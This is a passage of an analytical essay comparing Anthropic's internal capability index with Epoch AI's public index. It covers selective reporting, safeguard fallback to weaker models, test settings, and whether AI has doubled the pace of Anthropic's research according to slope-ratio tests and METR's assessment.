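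The Opus 4.7 card provides an indirect check on the 11 evaluations. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage from the card in which Anthropic compares the two April models with the trend of its earlier models, 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8. The trend rose by about 0.3 points in the nine days between the two releases, so Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7. That is close to the 4.2-point gap from the 11 evaluations.

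This check assumes that Anthropic dates its models by their release. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. If Anthropic dated the model from that day, the same distances from the trend would imply a gap of only 2.9 points.

The consultant's blog post allows a rough check on the size of an AECI point. He read the scores off the chart in the Opus 4.7 card and compared them with METR's time horizons for the same models. The logarithm of the 50% horizon correlated with the AECI, with an R² above 0.99. He used this relation to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview.

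The second horizon is 2.1 times the first, or 1.1 doublings. The models are 4.2 AECI points apart, so one doubling corresponds to about 3.8 points. Ho and colleagues found 4.5 points per doubling on the public ECI, so one AECI point seems roughly equivalent to one ECI point. The high R² is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are few models and both measures rise with almost every release. METR's own estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview is compatible with the prediction but too imprecise to test it.

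The two indices can give the same model different scores, even though their units are similar. Opus 4.7 was at 157 on Epoch's public index in mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, nearly 3 points above its AECI score on the 11 evaluations.

### From Fable 5 onwards

Another difficulty with the cards since June is that a single model can have two names. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is more capable than all of Anthropic's earlier models.

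Anthropic uses the highest-scoring configuration as a model's point on the trend, which would normally be Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5. Some of Fable 5's safeguards pass requests about developing advanced language models to an Opus model, so Fable 5's score on a benchmark in that field could partly reflect a weaker model. An AECI score for Mythos 5 applies to the same underlying model as Fable 5, but not to Fable 5 as a product.

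The card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, again has a section on the AECI. Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5. Epoch's September table puts Opus 5 less than a point below Fable 5.

Anthropic's trend line covers only its own models, and thezvi considers comparisons within the Claude family the right use of the index. These comparisons avoid much of the linking error because Claude models share the internal benchmarks. The AECI table also includes other companies' models, but their positions depend on Epoch's results and the sparse connection between the two blocks. The public index is the better source for comparing Claude and GPT models.

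## What outside evaluators measure and where their figures differ

The public index is independent only to the extent that its underlying scores are. Developers choose which of their own results to report, so Epoch AI relies on its own tests and on outside leaderboards to limit the resulting bias.

Selective reporting distorts a model's index score less when the index also includes other results. Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks and reports only the best four, and the errors in the results have a standard deviation of 4 index points. The four reported results will be about 2.9 points too high on average. If Epoch has 20 other, equally informative results for the model, the selection raises its index score by 0.5 points. If Epoch has just four others, as it might in the first days after a release, the score is 1.5 points too high.

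The effect is probably even smaller for today's leading models, because most of the benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old ones that leading models saturated long ago. Epoch added these old benchmarks to widen the range of difficulties.

Developers also influence the scores by deciding who may test a model before release. The first outside figures therefore come from testers the developer chose, though those figures can still be sound. For example, Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in cooperation with Anthropic and published its scores on the day each model came out.

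Epoch AI's cybersecurity index relies on developers' own scores far more than the general index does. The first version used about fifteen benchmarks, and for at least five of them Epoch took scores that AI companies had produced. OpenAI runs its own hacking puzzles, simulated networks and version of a web-security test called CVE-Bench. Anthropic runs SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. Epoch gave Mythos Preview 100% on SCONE-Bench based on a remark that the model had exploited every weakness tested. Four companies reported their own results on CyScenarioBench, which simulates attacks with several stages, and Epoch checked with the benchmark's maker that the results were comparable.

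### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so Epoch's general index covers only Fable 5, the public configuration of the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos 5, but the results it shared with Anthropic come from simulated network attacks, which provide little evidence of general capability.

Even a public model can be hard to test. Users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, would not expose its private test set on those terms, so it did not run its verified tests. Some other evaluators also withheld their unpublished questions. Anthropic then temporarily withdrew its newest models.

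The missing results tend to be from private questions, which protect best against contamination but which testers least want a company to store. A public score for a model with missing results therefore depends more on published questions, which may have been in its training data.

### Safeguards and fallback

Fable 5's safeguards screen every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal instead, unless they turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only a separate log entry records the change of model, so some testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

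Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Anthropic puts the average at under 5% of sessions, which suggests that benchmarks trigger the safeguards more often than ordinary use does. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that weaker models produced about 4% of the output. The earlier figure is a share of tasks and this one is a share of text, so the drop from 8% to 4% doesn't show that fallback became half as common.

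Testers had to choose between measuring the model and measuring the service that customers get. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's own. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure:

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
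| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, the stricter rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions about as well as Fable 5 answered the others, the safeguards must have flagged about 40% of the questions. GPQA questions have four answer options, so Epoch adjusts the scores for guessing. After that adjustment, and assuming a slope of 0.1, the two scores are 27 index points apart.

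The rule for scoring stopped tasks can matter much more than the fallback to a weaker model. Suppose a model would score 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and its safeguards stop 8% of the tasks. If a model 5 index points weaker takes over those tasks, the implied capability falls by about 0.4 points. If the tester counts the stopped tasks as failures, it falls by 3.6 points. Epoch collects results from many testers, so Fable 5's ECI may combine results scored under both rules.

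On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the tasks, but the evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The two percentages presumably count different things, so fallback rates from different sources may not be comparable.

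Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, gives a rough measure of how much switching models in the middle of a task lowers scores. R&D World (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's system card of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. If the other attempts succeeded as often as Mythos 5 did, those that fell back succeeded only about 70% of the time, well below Opus 4.8's usual rate. Either the safeguards flagged harder tasks, or Opus 4.8 does worse when continuing another model's work. At a slope of 0.1, the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 corresponds to 3 index points, although both have the same underlying model.

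Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be without its safeguards needs the score for the model alone, while a customer needs the score for the service, which includes the safeguards. The service's score can go out of date because Anthropic can change the safeguards at any time. For example, Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for security weaknesses but blocked Fable 5 from doing so.

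### How test settings change the result

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model exceeded 2%. In April 2025, Epoch, which created the benchmark, tested the released version and measured about 10%. The difference corresponds to 11 index points at a slope of 0.1.

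Epoch suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used more computing power per question, better software around the model or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a less demanding setting. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four standard errors with that many problems. But nobody has published a test that varies these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

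Artificial Analysis (2026) ran such a test for thinking effort, using Fable 5.1 on the same benchmarks at five settings. The model's index score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, where it produced eleven times as much text. Other leading models scored between 61 and 63 at their high settings, so Fable 5.1 ranked either first or behind four others, depending on its setting. One setting below the maximum, it still scored 65, and each task cost 28% less.

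Tools can also change how models rank. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (59.0% to 56.8%) but slightly lower with them (64.5% to 64.7%). GPT-5.5 gained almost 11 percentage points from tools, about twice as many as Mythos 5.

In agent benchmarks, a model works through a task step by step using a program that passes its commands to a computer, so the score reflects both the model and the program. OpenAI used its own program, Codex CLI, for GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench score. Agents' Last Exam likewise tested GPT-5.5 in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code.

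Time limits and prompts are also part of the set-up. On ExploitBench, Anthropic raised the time limit per attempt from 5 hours to 12 so that slow, high-effort runs would not end early. When it also told Opus 5 to keep trying whenever the model stopped too soon, the average score rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16. Epoch uses the better result on each task, with or without that instruction.

Some outside results can't be included in an index. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed. Epoch could not use this result because Epoch scores that test by the average number of steps completed, which the institute had not published.

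A developer may also have tested a different version of the model. Anthropic calculated the AECI score of Opus 5 on an earlier snapshot, which it considers representative of the final model, but versions can differ in capability. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5, some 3 months ahead of the earlier trend, while the April version was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. By contrast, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a statement that the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the released model.

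Differences between models tend to change less than the scores themselves when the test set-up changes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported CyScenarioBench scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. In its July card for Opus 5, it reported 47.0% and 24.4% for the same two models on a subset of nine challenges. At a slope of 0.1, each unchanged model gained between 4 and 5 index points, probably because of the choice of challenges, but the gap between the two only narrowed from 10.7 index points to 10.1.

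Artificial Analysis's scores on Humanity's Last Exam are lower than Anthropic's, but the gap between models is similar. In June, Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, 6 percentage points below Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 without tools. Fallback on 9% of the questions should explain only about one of those points. Artificial Analysis also gave Opus 4.8 less than 46%, compared with Anthropic's 49.8%. The lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore more than 7 points by Artificial Analysis's figures and 9 by Anthropic's. Subtracting Artificial Analysis's score for Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 would have given a lead of 13.

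### The two indices side by side

The table below compares AECI scores with the 1 September 2026 edition of Epoch's public index. The first two AECI scores come from the Opus 4.8 card and are based on 11 evaluations. The other two come from the Opus 5 card.

| Model | AECI (95% interval) | ECI (90% interval) | AECI minus ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 (no figures) | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | −1.8 |
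| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 (no figures) | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, Fable 5 on the ECI | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) | +0.5 |

Epoch's edition does not include Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the same day. Anthropic gives its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, an AECI score of 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0. That is about 2 points lower than Lee's later figure of 164 for Fable 5.1 on the public index. Mythos Preview has an AECI score but no general ECI in Epoch's table.

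The AECI score is lower for four of these five models, as might be expected. Epoch combines each model's best results from different settings, which raises Epoch's scores, and a strength shared by all Claude models may count for less on an index full of internal benchmarks. Fable 5's safeguards should have the opposite effect, because they lower some public results but not those of Mythos 5. The pattern could also be chance, since there are only five models and the errors are several points.

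The differences between ECI and AECI scores depend heavily on which editions of the indexes are compared. The July ECI score for Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder, was 3.1 points below its AECI score, but most of that difference was gone by 1 September. For Opus 4.7, the difference grew from 1.8 points in September to nearly 3 in mid-November. Anthropic's scores also change, because it refits the whole index whenever it adds models. It says the shifts are well within its error bars, but those bars extend 4 points or more to each side.

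### Why equal scores do not show that the scales agree

In July 2026 Fable 5 had a score of 161 on Epoch's index, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an AECI score of 161.3. The similarity of these scores does not necessarily mean that the independent measurement confirms the developer's.

Part of the agreement comes from how the scales are anchored. According to a caption in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic fixes the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch does. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, the two scales have to agree at both points, and any model not far above GPT-5 will get similar scores on both. Comparing how far above 150 each index places a model is more informative. In September, that distance was 12.5 points for Fable 5 on the ECI and 11.3 for Mythos 5 on the AECI, a difference of about 10%. For Opus 4.7, it was 5.9 points on the ECI and 4.1 on the AECI, a difference of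 30%.

The error bars are also too wide for matching scores to be strong evidence that the scales agree. Taken at face value, the September interval for Fable 5 and Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5 each correspond to a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.8 points if the errors are independent. Equal scores would then be only about 1.3 times as likely with scales that agreed exactly as with scales that differed by 2 points. If Anthropic's intervals are half as wide as they should be, that ratio falls to 1.1.

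One matching pair of scores also doesn't show that the units are the same size, because scales with different units can agree at one point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do at −40. Checking the units takes at least two models. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, the AECI rises by 8.0 points and the September ECI by 5.7. An AECI point might therefore be smaller than an ECI point, but the comparison with METR's time horizons suggested that the units are about equal. The two models' AECI scores come from different cards and different sets of benchmarks, which could account for the 2.3-point gap.

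### Whether the indices rank the models alike

Both indices rank Opus 4.7 below Opus 4.8, and both of these below the newer models. They differ on Opus 5, which is first on the AECI, just ahead of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, but third on the public index, behind Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. Overall, the indices give the same order for eight of the ten possible pairs among the five models.

Neither index strongly supports its own ranking of the top models. Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by 0.8 points on the AECI, but Anthropic calls the two scores statistically indistinguishable. If the errors are independent and the intervals are correct, the probability that Opus 5 is more capable is about 60%. Epoch's September figures give a probability of about 63% that Fable 5 is ahead.

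Anthropic also scored the two models on different sets of benchmarks, 67 for Mythos 5 and 40 for Opus 5, so at least 27 counted only for Mythos 5. Recalculating Mythos 5's score on the benchmarks available for Opus 5, as Anthropic did for older models in the Opus 4.8 card, would show whether Opus 5's small lead comes from the model or from the missing benchmarks.

The other results in the Opus 5 card don't settle which model ranks higher either. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of the six AI research tasks, including making a training program run faster. Mythos 5 did much better at writing attacks on the Firefox browser, succeeding in 88.4% of attempts compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

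## Using the scores to test whether progress has sped up

Anthropic tracks the AECI because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress take one. Anthropic has to determine both whether the pace has doubled and whether AI is the cause, and the index can help only with the first.

### The slope-ratio test

Anthropic plots each Claude model's best AECI score against time and drops every model that doesn't beat all earlier ones. It then picks a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side of it, and divides the slopes:

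slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

A ratio of 2 means that scores rise twice as fast as before. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the test with breakpoints at each of the three preceding models and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The card's text gives only this range, so the slopes below come from people who read them off the chart's legend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* supplied the last two rows. Dividing the slopes reproduces the published ratios.

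| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes barely differ, so nearly all of the spread comes from the later ones.

### How much depends on one score

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April, 61 days later. At 67.4 points a year, that is a gain of 11.3 points. An error in the gain changes the ratio by

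error in points / (earlier slope × years between the models)

Anthropic's intervals for later models extend about 4 points to each side. An error of that size changes the ratio by 1.5:

| Gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 (4 points lower) | 43 | 2.8 |
| 8 (read off the chart by eye) | 48 | 3.1 |
| 11.3 (implied by the legend) | 67 | 4.3 |
| 15.3 (4 points higher) | 91 | 5.8 |

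The ratio is less sensitive with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. The later line then covers three models over four and a half months. If Mythos Preview's score is off by 4 points, the ratio of 1.86 becomes roughly 1.2 or 2.5, so the pace of progress could have risen slightly or more than doubled.

The legend's slopes also don't quite fit the release dates. At 28.8 points a year, scores would have risen by 10.6 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which is less than the 11.3 points implied between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview alone. Opus 4.6 would then have scored no higher than Opus 4.5, and the test would have excluded it.

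Anthropic may have used other dates. If the 8-point gain read off the chart is right, a slope of 67.4 points a year implies that the two models' dates are 43 days apart. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and they presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too. The dates must be of the same kind for both models, because counting Mythos Preview from 24 February and Opus 4.6 from its public release would leave only 19 days between them and give a ratio of almost 10.

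Keeping only record-breaking models also introduces a bias. A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record, and later models are then less likely to set one. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card and scored about 4 points lower, so the test leaves it out, although including it would have pulled the later line down.

Most importantly, a single model after the breakpoint can't show whether the pace has changed for good. Suppose scores jump once and then rise at the old pace. Measured from the breakpoint to the newest model, the ratio is

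1 + jump / (earlier slope × years since the breakpoint)

With the figures from the Opus 4.7 card, a jump of 5.8 points on top of a trend of 13.6 points a year gives a ratio of 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after a year. If the pace had instead doubled at the breakpoint, the ratio would stay near 2.

### Anthropic's own checks

To check the result, Anthropic recalculated the slope ratio after removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it describes the ratio as relatively stable. It also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available at that time.

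The second check tests whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it comes out, for example because too few benchmarks are hard enough to limit its score. If earlier Claude models had also started far above the trend and later fallen back to it, Mythos Preview's jump would be little evidence that progress has sped up. Anthropic published no figures for either check, so readers can't tell how far the ratio moved or how unusual Mythos Preview was.

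### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons why this did not show that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence is that the people who made the advances told Anthropic that AI had not helped them significantly. The models available to them were older and weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that this is also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the research are confidential, though it shared some of them with outside reviewers.

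Anthropic also points out that the slope of the scores up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave, whereas the policy concerns how the new model will affect the pace of later work. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but earlier AI models could still have caused it.

The third reason is that, according to Anthropic, overall progress speeds up much less than staff productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

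*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* contrasts this with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. A simple formula shows how far apart the two estimates are:

progress multiplier = productivity gain ^ elasticity

The elasticity is how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic's estimate implies a value of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. With Anthropic's value, a fourfold gain in output makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's, a 5.6-fold gain would double its pace. The answer under the policy therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. The productivity figure is weak too, because it comes from an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses. Respondents chose from fixed options, and an example in the question may have influenced them.

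Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic notes that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

Outsiders can run the slope-ratio test on public scores, but they can't use it to confirm this jump, because Mythos Preview has no general score on Epoch's index. They can't check the interviews either. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

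A month later, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of this kind. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

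### Was it eight months of progress in two?

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the largest slope ratio. Two months at 4.28 times the earlier pace equal 8.6 months at that pace. The essay also gives scores read off the chart by eye, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point difference equals only about six months of progress at the earlier pace.

The Opus 4.7 card supports a figure between these two, because it puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the older trend. If Opus 4.6 was on that trend, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two months. An error of 4 points would change the seven-month estimate by three and a half months in either direction.

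Part of the jump may be due to Anthropic optimising its models for its internal benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump. The essay's author doubts the conversion because it gave at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, a score that doesn't match its public one.

Another possible explanation is an unusually large training run. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ calculations to train Mythos Preview. But the essay points out that this is roughly the amount expected from the long-term growth in training compute, so it wouldn't by itself explain a jump above the trend. A run of that size could still be unusually large for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have used less compute than the largest models elsewhere. The essay concludes that the jump was probably an outlier.

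The best outside evidence that the jump was real comes from cybersecurity, where Epoch put the April version about 7 months ahead of trend. The model was especially strong in that field, so this result may overstate the general advance.

### What the later models showed

Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above the older trend. It was released too soon after Mythos Preview for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it, so the models released from June onwards are more informative. The table extends the older trend at 13.6 points a year and places it 1.0 point below Opus 4.7. The last column divides the pace since Opus 4.6 by the older pace, assuming Opus 4.6 was on the trend.

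| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | Older trend on that date | Points above trend | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.3 | 152.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 153.1 | 1.0 | not a record |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 156.8 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2 | 3.8 | not a record |

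The scores come from several cards with different sets of benchmarks, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, none of the newer models was much further above the old trend than Mythos Preview had been, as would be expected if scores had jumped once and then risen at the old pace. A single jump of 5.5 points would produce slope ratios of 2.2 in June and 1.9 in July, close to the 2.3 and 1.8 in the table.

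However, the record-setting models also fit a lasting doubling in the rate of progress that began in February. If scores had risen 27.2 points a year from then on, Opus 5 would have scored 163.1, only a point more than it did. Mythos Preview was about 3 points above this trend, and Mythos 5.1, the unreleased counterpart of Fable 5.1, was 4 points below it. Each score has an error of about 4 points, so the released models' scores can't show which account is right.

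In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. That finding does not rule out a doubling with other causes, or one that had not yet lasted long enough. Anthropic judged the model to be as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, but still far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

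### The public trend

Epoch's public index shows no comparable speed-up in 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score from any company rises by 14 to 15 points a year, depending on the edition and period. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 166, also about 15 points a year.

The industry's best score and Anthropic's can rise at different speeds without any contradiction. If a company starts behind the leader and catches up, its scores rise faster than the industry's best. The public index also covers few unreleased models, so it would not show a recent speed-up inside a company.

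The public trend sped up earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress. On three of the measures, including the ECI, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch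 could not give a precise growth rate. A jump and a lasting change of pace can therefore happen together, and it takes many models to separate them.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they could examine information that the public scores leave out. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR published its findings on 5 November. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

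METR also saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. It quotes METR's main AECI result, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

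METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The baseline period falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024, so this would be a further speed-up.

Including unreleased models changed the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models it had included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

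A rough calculation supports that argument. A one-off jump of 5.8 points, halfway through a year at the old pace, would give a slope ratio between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on how the later line is fitted, which is at the bottom of METR's interval. If the older pace was 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would put Anthropic's best model about 12 points above the old trend after a year. Opus 5 was only 5 points above it in July, so the unreleased models, whose scores are not public, would have to account for most of the difference.

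Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its progress at the time, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index may also exaggerate the speed-up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Progress on messier work, where success is harder to define, could be slower. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look faster.

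### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant and direct the work themselves.

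METR gave little weight to employees' own estimates. In informal polls, employees judged that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast under the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April estimate, and 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's. Even an accurate poll would therefore not show whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

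METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its judgement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

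Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

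Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how it counts the speed-up. If the pace is 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With the same 80% share, the AECI figure of 1.9 gives 1.7, and the ends of METR's interval give 1.4 and 2.4. On a strict reading, which counts only AI's contribution, the best estimate is therefore just short of a doubling. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work.

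Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up had been close to a doubling since the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

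METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

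## Methods for combining or discounting the two kinds of score

METR could examine Anthropic's internal results, but most readers have only the score the developer publishes on release day and an independent score, which usually comes later. How much the independent score adds depends on what the reader wants to know and how much the developer has disclosed.

### Comparing models within one index

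The most reliable method, which also needs the least information, is to use only the difference between two models' scores from the same edition of one index. An error that shifts both scores equally cancels out, as does any constant offset between the AECI and the ECI.

Readers can therefore compare the gaps that the two indices report:

| Comparison | Gap on the AECI | Gap on the ECI, September 2026 |
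|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 minus Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 minus Mythos 5 (AECI) or Fable 5 (ECI) | +0.8 | −0.9 |

In each row, both AECI scores come from the same system card. The first gap is the same on both indices to within half a point, although each model's score differs between the indices by about 2 points. The second gap is small enough on both indices to count as a tie.

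Artificial Analysis's index shows what happens when someone mixes editions. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports the scores of two models in three versions, which the company published within about a week in September 2026:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Lead of Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

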